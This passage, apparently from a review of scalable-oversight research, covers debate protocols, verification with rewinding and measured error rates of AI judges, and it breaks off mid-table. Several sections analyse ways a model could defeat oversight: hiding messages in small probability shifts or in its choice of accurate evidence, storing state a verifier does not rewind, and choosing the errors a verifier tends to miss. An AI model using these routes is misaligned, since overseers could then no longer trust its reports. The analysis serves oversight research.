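Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by not dividing the claim into subclaims. The claimant writes out every step of its argument, the challenger points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the conclusion is false, some written step must be wrong, and the challenger can find it by redoing the work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a computation of T steps with consistent human judgments, the honest side needs on the order of T log T steps, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a constant number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

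A constant number of human answers can still be a large number. When people's answers vary from one occasion to the next, the debaters argue about the probability of an answer, and the judge estimates it by sampling. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) reprints a version of the protocol in which the judge draws 192d² log 100 samples, where d = 150K and K measures how strongly the final result responds to small shifts in the human answers. With K = 1, this comes to about 20 million answers to the same question. The constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, but these would have to be much smaller before the protocol could be used with people.

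The more basic limitation is that there has to be a complete argument people could check, and the claimant has to write all of it down. For a large program, that means explaining how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

### Putting probabilities on subclaims

In prover-estimator debate, the prover still divides its claim into subclaims, but its opponent, the estimator, now gives each one a probability of being true. The prover must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

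In the example of the 600-digit number, the prover might divide the range into ten parts that are equally likely to contain the factor. Exactly one of the ten subclaims is false, so the estimator gives each a 90% probability of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't reliably pick a probability to correct. If neither side can locate the flaw, the estimator now wins.

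Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's. Their proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself until the prover can't distinguish the estimates from the truth. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that someone with access to human judgments could check.

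An honest prover is sure of winning only if it can find a stable way to divide its claim into subclaims that it can solve. In a stable division, small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the main claim. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable than an argument with redundancy. If the estimator gives every step 99% instead of 100%, each error is only one percentage point, which leaves the prover little to dispute. Yet if the steps were independent, these estimates would imply only a 37% chance that the whole chain holds. A program with many overlapping tests is easier to defend, because a few tests could fail without undermining the conclusion.

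The protocol has to reject a true claim when every efficient argument for it is unstable, because it can't use unstable arguments to distinguish true claims from false ones. It could therefore be safe but of little use on questions that depend on long, delicate reasoning.

The definition of stability also caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which used conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it. The authors supplied a Lean proof for the 2023 paper's main theorem on varying human judgments.

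### Checking without an honest opponent

Debate theorems assume that one of the two models argues for the correct answer, but two copies of the same model might share a blind spot or cooperate against the judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the second model, leaving a single prover. No efficient single-prover method works for every computation that includes human judgments, because one false judgment among a million might decide the result, and a verifier that samples a few hundred would almost certainly miss it. The paper therefore restricts its protocols to robust computations, whose output stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judgments change.

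*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduces the verifier's work in this kind of proof. The prover first commits to a list of answers for all the human judgments that the computation needs. The verifier checks that the claimed output follows from the list, using an established technique that lets it read only small parts of a long proof. It then samples answers from the list at random and compares them with real human judgments.

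If the output is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so k samples miss all of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^k. With ε = 1%, about 460 samples give at least a 99% chance of finding a wrong answer, regardless of the list's length.

The prover must not be able to tailor its answers to questions it has already seen. The verifier can prevent this because the prover is a model running on a machine the verifier controls. Once the list is fixed, the verifier can save the prover's state, ask for one entry, and restore the saved state before asking for another. The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The honest prover's work grows linearly with the size of the computation. After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier does far less work than the computation takes.

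The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere the verifier doesn't rewind. If the prover is an agent that writes files or sends messages, the verifier would need to be able to restore the agent's environment along with the model.

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on a majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses by an image classifier, each based on six pixels of a handwritten digit. The verifier looked up about 80 guesses, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a wrong result. At the largest size, the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly. The researchers chose images for which the vote was not close, and they note that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling guesses itself. The experiment therefore measures how much work the protocol takes, and it is still unclear how many real oversight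 tasks are robust enough for it.

Some tasks clearly depend on a single small detail. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate opens with legal contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. If one comma can decide the outcome, ε is tiny, and the verifier has to sample nearly everything. Doubly-efficient debate can handle such a contract if an honest challenger finds the comma.

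### People who make mistakes while checking

These proofs treat human judgments as the definition of a correct answer. If the people consulted share a bias, such as trusting confident prose, the protocol accepts whatever follows from their biased judgments. Giving the provers more computing power doesn't help, because the error is in the judgments that define correctness.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, deal with a narrower problem, in which a correct answer exists independently but the person may slip while checking it. In their main example, a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The schedule has to satisfy J requirements, and in each round the organizer checks one at random. If the schedule has a conflict, a correctly executed check passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J. Suppose the organizer executes each check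 correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case a botched check always passes, so the bound becomes

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The organizer starts with an evidence value of 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after every pass. It accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ and rejects the claim at the first failure. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model adapts its answers. If the model responds adequately with probability at least a in each round, the organizer accepts a true claim after K passes with probability at least (ac)^K.

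These guarantees can conflict badly. With J = 100, c = 0.95 and δ = 5%, the organizer needs 314 passes, which is more work than going through all 100 requirements once. Even if the model always responds adequately, the theorem guarantees only about a one-in-ten-million chance of accepting a correct schedule, because any slip might cause a rejection.

Random checks are more useful when each one has a good chance of exposing a false claim. To check whether C is the product of two matrices A and B, a person can choose a random vector r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, a person who redoes the whole multiplication may make a mistake 6.2% of the time, which is above the 5% target for false acceptance. A person who divides the same total effort among five random checks accepts a false claim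 at most 3.3% of the time and accepts a true one at least 91% of the time.

That advantage depends on assumed values for how taxing each procedure is. If the full multiplication were half as taxing, its error bound would fall to 3.4% and it would also meet the target. The value of c must also hold whatever the model writes, including text designed to confuse the person doing the check. Zhang and colleagues leave it to those applying the method to justify a value for each application. They have no estimate for humans because their simulations used language models instead of people.

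### Accurate statements with a hidden purpose

A debater usually has several honest ways to win, and it can choose among them for reasons other than winning. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could show that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The verdict would be correct, but the judge would also have received a message about the cause of the damage, which nobody had asked about.

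They analyse this possibility in doubly-efficient debate with varying human answers, where the prover reports a probability at each step and the challenger tolerates small errors. The prover can shift every report by a small amount Δ, upward if a hidden hypothesis is true and downward if it is false. Shifts below 1/(16d) barely affect the prover's chance of winning. Over T steps, though, the information in the transcript about the hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until it reaches a substantial share of the maximum possible. With d = 150, the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points, and at that size Δ²T reaches 1 after about six million steps.

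The theorem is about information in a transcript. It doesn't show that a human judge would notice the message or be swayed by it. Testing that would take an experiment with people.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the challenger object to the average deviation over the last W reports, which exposes persistent shifts of 1/(d√W) or more. A prover that shifts its reports by that much wins at most 1 debate in 150, while an honest prover with a true claim wins at least 3 in 5. The window has to be longer than 256 steps to catch shifts that previously passed as harmless, and a longer window gives the judge more work. The remedy probably wouldn't help with the bridge, where every piece of evidence can be accurate but the selection is biased.

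### From the theorems to trained models

The protocols all start from a procedure whose steps people could judge, at least in principle. Proofs and programs come with such a procedure, but questions like whether a line of research is promising or a policy is fair often don't. People who disagree about the answer to such a question may also disagree about which subclaims would support it. A debate between two models may still be informative, but these theorems don't guarantee that the honest side will win.

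These proofs also describe what the best strategies achieve, and a trained model may not have found those strategies. Irving and colleagues only hope that self-play will come close to an equilibrium. They worry that debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to answer dishonest arguments, and then lose to a dishonest variant. In prover-estimator debate, the soundness proof holds the prover's strategy fixed while the estimator responds to it, whereas ordinary training changes both at once. Experiments on debate can show how close particular models come to an equilibrium, but they can't rule out a better dishonest strategy that training hasn't found yet.

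A debate system may also stop using human judgments after training. In the 2023 proposal for doubly-efficient debate, reinforcement during training relies on people to settle disputes, but in use the system accepts the claimant's output unless the challenger objects. An output is therefore certified when a trained model raises no objection, and that model may miss the same errors as the claimant.

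## Measured verifier errors as models improve

Researchers test whether better models make errors that are harder to catch by giving one verifier the work of several generators and comparing how often it accepts their wrong answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues did this in *Variation in Verification* (2025), using 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each model served as both generator and verifier on problems from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 testing knowledge and 901 in natural-language reasoning. The verifier received a problem and a solution but no answer key, wrote out its reasoning, and judged whether the solution was correct.

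### The same judges on stronger models' answers

Most judges accepted most correct answers from every generator, but they accepted a much larger share of wrong answers as the generators got stronger. In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. Even if it accepted every correct answer, its approval would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by about 3 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. The trend appeared in all three subject areas and for nearly all the judges, including two that reason at length before answering.

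The stronger models' errors didn't simply come from harder problems. Zhou and colleagues compared rejection rates only on problems that every generator got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, using one wrong answer per problem from each. They also had another model search about 99,000 wrong solutions for contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers. These were less common in the work of stronger generators. In their case studies, a strong model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so nothing later looks wrong.

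The fall from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect somewhat, because the judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models and may make similar mistakes. Wrong answer keys could also contribute. If a key is wrong, a strong generator will often give the correct answer and a good judge will accept it, which the study would count as a false accept.

Judges recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, but showed no consistent trend in rejecting wrong ones. They tend to solve the problem themselves and compare results, so a judge that gets the problem wrong may reject a correct solution. In 39% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake. Judges also need much lower false-accept rates on hard problems, and these judges did not have them.

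The study's third finding is that models that solve more problems are usually better judges, though the benefit depends on the problems' difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured judging by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own solve rate on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, it levelled off at around 0.65 in mathematics and barely improved in the other two areas. Judges did worse than guessing on some hard multiple-choice questions. For example, a judge that always picks a wrong option on three-option questions rejects every correct answer and accepts the wrong answers that match its own. These are about half of the wrong answers, so its balanced accuracy is 0.25.

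A stronger judge helped little in some of the cases where people would most want one. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B by discarding the answers each judge rejected and measuring how much the share of correct answers rose. On very easy and very hard problems, and with strong generators, neither judge raised that share by more than about 10 percentage points, and GPT-4o had little advantage. Filtering helped weaker generators more. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

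Zhou and colleagues think judging performance levels off on hard problems because even their best judges solved at most about 60% of them. If so, a much stronger judge could do better on the same problems. But solving problems well doesn't guarantee judging them well. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of the easiest mathematics problems, yet their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 0.1.

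### Why two results on programming tests seem to conflict

The first result of this kind for code tests seems to show the opposite trend. Stroebl and colleagues found that among programs that passed the tests, those by weaker models were more likely to be wrong. The relationship was close to linear across several model families. They used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and the longer test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as ground truth.

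Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. In one task, the program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers and still passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Incorrect programs that passed also tended to have worse style, for example by ignoring the requested naming convention. Style was therefore still a clue to correctness for these models, at least on average.

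Iyengar reanalysed Stroebl and colleagues' released samples and found that stronger models' wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. On HumanEval+, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept (the false-accept rate) rises from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with model ability is 0.97 across 17 models. On MBPP+, the correlation is 0.95 across 10 models. Iyengar calls this measure the "false positive rate" and presents the result as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues use that term for the share of accepted programs that are wrong.

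The false-accept rate can rise even as accepted programs become more reliable. Suppose the tests accept every correct program. If a weak model gets 20 programs out of 100 right and 5% of its wrong ones pass, the tests accept 24 programs, of which 4 (17%) are wrong. If a strong model gets 90 right and 31% of its wrong ones pass, the tests accept about 93, of which about 3 (3%) are wrong. The share of wrong programs falls because the strong model writes only 10 of them, compared with the weak model's 80, which outweighs the sixfold rise in the false-accept rate.

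Accepted programs become more reliable as long as the odds of a correct program, p/(1 − p), grow by a larger factor than the false-accept rate. In the example, the odds grow 36-fold. But people tend to give stronger models harder work. If the strong model got fewer than about 61% of its tasks right and its false-accept rate stayed at 31%, its accepted programs would be wrong more often than the weak model's. If it got 50% right, 24% of its accepted programs would be wrong.

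### Scores that rise with the generator

Reward models showed a similar effect, but it disappeared when each generator had its own passing score. Iyengar compared how 19 reward models scored mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. With one passing score for both generators, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of the 19. When he set each generator's passing score so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce.

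These reward models seem to have scored the larger model's answers higher, whether right or wrong, but could still tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as they could for the smaller model. Resetting the threshold corrects for this, but it requires labelled answers from each new generator and isn't possible with a fixed test suite, which has no threshold. The comparison covers only two generators from one family, so a larger difference in ability might have an effect that resetting can't remove.

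The same kind of shift might explain part of what Zhou and colleagues found. Suppose a judge gives each answer an internal score, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. If the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones, moving both curves up by the same amount could raise those rates to 99.9% and 83%. The judge would be just as able to tell right answers from wrong ones, but its threshold would be far too low. We can't tell from yes-or-no verdicts how much of the rise in false accepts comes from such a shift and how much comes from errors that are harder to detect. Asking the same judges for graded scores would help separate the two causes and show how much a stricter threshold could recover.

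### Blind spots that models share

A judge that solves the problem itself will approve a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined this by having each model grade others against its own answers. Judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

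This can happen even when false-accept rates rise with ability. Suppose a judge has the same false-accept rates as before on the two programming models and accepts 90% of correct answers. For the weak model, it accepts 4 wrong answers and rejects 2 right ones, overstating the score by 2 points. For the strong model, it accepts about 3 wrong answers and rejects 9 right ones, understating the score by about 6 points.

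Judges from different companies can still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) as finding that errors correlate across providers. It found the same pattern between language models and another kind of automated judge, and using each company's higher-tier model didn't remove it. The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Some of the shared "errors" may really be disagreements among the human raters, or conventions that nobody had explained to the judges. The data can't separate these causes from blind spots that come from similar training.

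Stronger judges may share more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had judges choose the better answer in pairs from RewardBench, where the preferred answer is already known. Frontier models were more accurate than open-weight ones, but the errors of frontier models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, almost the same as between different Gemini models. The average correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight judge was 0.07.

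Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1%. With a correlation of 0.07, both would be wrong on 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.42, both would be wrong on 4.8%, so a second frontier judge would miss nearly half of the first one's errors. Open-weight judges add more independent evidence but are less accurate, and the panel with the most independent errors didn't always have the most accurate majority vote.

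On a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the frontier judges lost most of their advantage in accuracy. A panel of GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared more errors than the open-weight judges did, but a panel of Gemini models shared about as many as the open-weight judges. The study doesn't identify the cause of the shared errors. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on verifier errors, cites an estimate that nine frontier judges provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

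The overlap can be large among older judges too. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Generators also tend to fail on the same tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, 26 were not resolved by any of 175 submitted systems. But failing on the same task doesn't necessarily create a shared blind spot, because if the systems produce different wrong answers, comparing them can reveal that something is wrong.

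### Whether the checker has to be stronger

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a verifier from another model family can catch a generator's errors without being more capable than the generator. The verifier calculates the probability of each token (a small unit of text) in the generator's answer. Answers to which it assigns very low probability are more likely to be wrong.

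They scored this signal by how often a randomly chosen wrong answer is more surprising than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 as chance. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average score was 0.73, against 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. The MMLU score had almost no correlation (0.12) with how much more accurate the verifier was than the generator, and some of the best results came from pairs of models of about the same size. On TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, the correlation was 0.63, and the score rose from 0.59 for pairs with a small difference in accuracy to 0.78 for pairs with a large one.

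Gorbett and Jana suggest that models from different families make different confident mistakes on multiple-choice questions, but that on open-ended factual questions the verifier needs knowledge the generator lacks. In their data, the signal rises sharply only when the generator is wrong and the verifier would have been right, which fits the work on shared errors. When Qwen2.5-7B checked the similarly accurate Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the score fell to 0.42, worse than chance.

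The MMLU result is weaker evidence for equally capable verifiers than it first appears, because models of the same size can differ a lot in ability. In the pair with the highest reported score, 0.90, the verifier was about 15 points more accurate than the generator. With at most 15 pairs of models, the data are also compatible with a fairly strong benefit from a more capable verifier. Gorbett and Jana tested no verifier weaker than the generator and no model with more than 8 billion parameters. If frontier models share more of their errors, a similarly capable verifier from another company may be less useful at the frontier than it was in this study.

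Token surprise is also a limited check. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 0.62 on average, while having the verifier work out its own answer and compare scored 0.90. The second method takes much more compute, but the gap suggests that the results for token surprise may not carry over to judges that reason about a solution.

### Finding the actual flaw

A judge can reject a wrong solution for a bad reason. To test whether a judge finds the real error, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws*, five collections of solutions in which experts had marked the errors. The collections cover medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, an artificial language. The team asked models to decide whether a solution was flawed and to explain the flaw, then used a Claude model to compare the explanations with the experts' notes.

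The table shows the best model's results on part of the material, next to those of human experts where available. The F1 score combines precision with the true-accept rate, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1): model | Experts | Naming the flaw: model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions chosen to be difficult | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 0.80 | – | 69% | – |
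| Questions based on theorems | 0.87 | – | 87% | – |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Flawed arguments with a correct conclusion | – | – | 40% | 26% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |

The science score is less impressive than it looks, because half of the solutions were flawed and accepting all of them would score 0.67. When Recchia and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one, its account of the first error matched the experts' 79% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model without that help. The models evidently missed some errors that they could recognise when given a correct solution.

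GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying what was wrong. In a debate or code review, an objection that names the wrong flaw may mislead the person who has to act on it, even if the verdict is right.

The hardest errors to name were in arguments that reached a correct conclusion about a program but missed the problem with it. A verifier that checks only the conclusion would accept all of them. The experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the low scores probably reflect ambiguity in the task.

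On the medical questions, most of the models did better than a clinician working alone. A panel of clinicians might have done better, and the reference labels came from several clinicians. Still, the result suggests that a single expert may already be a weaker verifier than a model on some questions with an agreed answer.

### Ordinary errors and deliberate ones

All of these studies rely on tasks with known answers, which excludes most of the work that overseers can't check. The studies that compare accept rates across generators also used models that are now well behind the frontier, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B. The 2026 measurements with frontier judges cover how often the judges make the same mistakes, but not how accept rates change as the generator improves.

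A verifier's measured error rate also depends on where the errors it is tested on come from. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make, so testers should measure it on that generator's mistakes. By this standard, results on artificial errors are hard to interpret. In *Checking the Checkers*, one reward model accepted only 2% of wrong answers, but researchers had created those answers by corrupting other ones. The reward model's false-accept rate on a strong model's natural mistakes could be much higher.

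Some of the flaws in *FindTheFlaws* are natural mistakes by models, while experts wrote others or prompted models to insert them. Recchia and colleagues caution that deceptive models, or models trained to win debates, might make different kinds of errors. If a verifier accepts 5% of a model's ordinary errors, a model that learned to recognise those errors could choose one of them whenever it gave a wrong answer. The verifier's false-accept rate could then approach 100%, even though the verifier itself had not changed.

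## Experiments that spend more compute on verification

A developer can spend inference compute on verification by sampling more candidates for a verifier to choose from, collecting more verdicts on each candidate, or letting the verifier reason for longer before each verdict. Researchers have tried all three on problems with known answers. The gains vary a lot, depending mostly on whether the verifier's mistakes are random or repeat every time. Formal proof checkers are a separate case because a single verdict is already close to certain.

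### More candidates

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows with the number of attempts. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system of the time solved 43%. An attempt counted as a solution if its patch passed the benchmark's own tests. A developer with a new bug has no such tests and needs another way to find the patch that works.

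Iyengar's analysis of the same team's mathematics samples shows how much can be lost at that point. Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, up to 10,000 times each. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, reached 98%. Answer voting, which submits the most common final answer, stayed near 43% accuracy. Because voting needs no judge, researchers use it as the baseline a verifier has to beat. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most common answer to each problem. If 5% of samples give the right answer and 20% agree on a wrong one, drawing thousands more only makes the wrong result more certain. Llama's most common answer was evidently wrong on more than half of the problems.

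Coverage grows more slowly with additional samples than one would expect from a model's average solve rate. Llama solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten samples would cover 96% of them, but they actually cover 61%, because Llama almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing Gemma-7B's samples with Llama's raised coverage by only 1.6 percentage points, because Gemma-7B tends to fail on the same problems. If the two models' failures were independent, the gain would have been about 5 points.

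Generating more candidates keeps improving results when the verifier rarely accepts wrong answers. CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, comes with public tests that reject nearly all wrong programs. In Iyengar's experiments, compute equivalent to 4 samples from a small model was enough to solve 2.9% of these problems, and compute equivalent to 256 samples was enough to solve 15.3%. Stopping at the first program that passes and using the saved compute on unsolved problems added about half a percentage point on average.

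With very few candidates, a verifier can lower the score. One coding agent resolved 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with a single attempt each. Discarding every patch that a language-model verifier rated below 50% cut this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct and the agent had no second attempt. This scoring treats a missing patch and a wrong patch as equally bad, so a team that would much rather have no patch than a faulty one might still want the filter.

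### More verdicts on each candidate

Iyengar tested panels of judges using released verdicts from eight language models on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call goes to a randomly chosen judge, and the majority verdict is final. The questions come from MATH-500 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

On MATH-500, going from one verifier call to nine raised the true-accept rate from 93% to just over 95%, but also raised the false-accept rate from 51% to 53%. The success rate, meaning the share of problems with a correct submission, changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, depending on the number of candidates. On GPQA, nine calls cut false accepts by a quarter and slightly increased true accepts. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates, 3.3 points with 16 and 4.8 points with 64.

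The MATH-500 and GPQA results differ because the judges' mistakes are spread differently. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers get past at least six of the eight judges, so they also survive a majority vote. GPQA seems to have fewer such answers. On 61% of the MATH-500 problems, voting raised the ratio of false accepts to true accepts, which lowered the precision ceiling.

Even on GPQA, if a judge call costs as much as generating an answer, always making nine calls left success 3.8 points below the best division of the same budget between answers and judge calls. Always making one call left it 2.6 points below. A developer can find a good division from a small labelled pilot. Iyengar's predictions from 32 samples per question came within 0.2 points of the real gains on GPQA. Predictions that assumed the same judge error rates for every question were at least twice the real gains, because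 judges behave differently on hard questions.

### Weighted panels and finer scores

A majority vote counts every judge equally, regardless of accuracy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) introduced Weaver, which combines many weak judges and reward models into one score and gives more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. Iyengar found that submitting the answer with the highest Weaver score solved 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the panel of judges. On GPQA, the same procedure reached about 43%, worse than asking a single judge once (46% to 49%).

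Part of the difference may come from the selection rule. The panel procedure picks at random among accepted answers, while the Weaver procedure picks the answer with the highest score. If some wrong answers score higher than any right one, drawing more candidates makes the Weaver procedure more likely to pick a wrong answer.

The paper on Weaver also fits curves to predict each method's ceiling. On a set of college-level exam questions, the fitted ceilings are 99% for coverage, 84% for Weaver and 72% for answer voting. These extrapolations deserve little trust, partly because the fitted ceiling for answer voting on another set is 100%, which would require the model's most common answer to be right on every question. Dorner and colleagues' proof that results on a small budget are almost no guide to the limit also applies here.

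*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses information that a judge model's written score leaves out. In its experiments on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out through the command line, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared pairs of attempts at the same task. When the model wrote one score for each attempt, the two scores tied 27% of the time. But the model also assigns a probability to every score it might write, and the paper uses those probabilities to compute a weighted average of the possible scores. An attempt for which the model splits its probability between 14 and 15 therefore gets a higher score than one for which it puts all the probability on 14.

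In one example, two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared its output with the new query's. The other agent built a fresh database and never checked that the results matched on the real one. The judge noticed the problem but described it so mildly that a coarse score could easily fail to reflect it.

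The table shows how often the judge preferred the successful attempt in such a pair, where guessing would give 50%.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| From the coarsest scale to 20 score levels | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16, averaged | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| From one criterion to three, averaged | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

All three changes helped, though the numbers come from only 200 attempts. Averaging three criteria also means averaging three evaluations. The gain from repetition is small for sixteen times the compute. If the judge's errors were only random noise of similar size on every pair, averaging sixteen independent evaluations would have raised accuracy from 74.7% to more than 99%. The judge was still wrong on more than a fifth of pairs, so most of its errors must repeat from one evaluation to the next.

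Comparing every pair also takes a lot of compute, since twenty attempts make 190 pairs. Kwok and colleagues first arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in first place and once in second, which cancels any preference for one position. They then compare every attempt with the few that did best. If they keep the top three, the two steps take 74 comparisons. The full method solved 86.5% of Terminal-Bench. A perfect selector choosing among all the attempts on the benchmark's public leaderboard would have solved 98.9%, although that pool may be larger than the one their method chose from.

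### Longer reasoning before a verdict

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on the work of models that were then close to the frontier. They collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent mathematics olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking all 1,860 steps. They rejected a step if it was wrong, lacked proper justification or relied on an earlier mistake, and accepted 58% of the steps.

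They scored verifiers by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct steps accepted and the share of wrong steps rejected. A verifier that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses scores 50. The weaker verifiers came close to accepting everything. GPT-4.1's score of 24.7 and its balanced accuracy imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps and rejected only about 14% of wrong ones. In one case, Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted without comment a step that claimed two polynomials were identical but showed only that they agreed at a single point.

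Longer reasoning helped substantially. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased the score of the open model gpt-oss-120B from 61.5 to 74.6 and that of the smaller gpt-oss-20B from 59.7 to 70.9. It improved GPT-5's score by a relative 12%. Even at the high setting, gpt-oss-120B's results imply that it accepted nearly 40% of wrong steps. Some of these errors result from earlier ones, since a verifier that misses an early mistake will probably accept the steps that depend on it.

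Voting over several quick verdicts did not produce the same gain. Pandit and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts from gpt-oss-20B at its low reasoning setting and took majority votes of 4 to 16 of them, which were hardly more accurate than a single verdict. They suggest that checking a proof is inherently sequential, so a verifier benefits more from spending longer on each step than from checking the whole proof quickly many times. Voting would also fail to help if the model repeated the same errors across samples. The test covered one model at its lowest setting, so voting might still help verifiers that reason at length.

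How a developer asks for the verdict also affects the score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5 when prompted to find the first wrong step, and 62.8 when prompted to judge every step, with the researchers taking the first step it rejected as its answer. The same change lowered Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6. Judging every step seems to help only a model that can recognise the errors when it checks them.

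Pandit and colleagues also found that the three frontier models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, and took this as a hopeful sign that verifying is easier than solving. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because a model that accepted every step would be right about exactly the steps it had written correctly, so the models only had to do better than accepting everything to get this result.

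### Whether the compute would do more elsewhere

A verifier that reasons about each solution can use as much compute as writing another solution. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared these two uses of compute under equal budgets. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the comparison found verification by reasoning needed up to 8 times as much compute to match answer voting, and gave only marginal gains at 128 times. *When To Solve, When To Verify* also concluded that the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of verifications per solution. Under its fitted rule, a tenfold increase in compute allows about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each.

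Montgomery and colleagues trained a much smaller verifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, to read a solution and return a single score with no written reasoning. They used it to score 32 solutions per question from a model about twenty times its size. Scoring all 32 added about 2% to the compute used to generate them, whereas checking each one once with a verifier that writes out its reasoning added more than 150%. AIME, in the table, is an American school mathematics competition.

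| How the answer is chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
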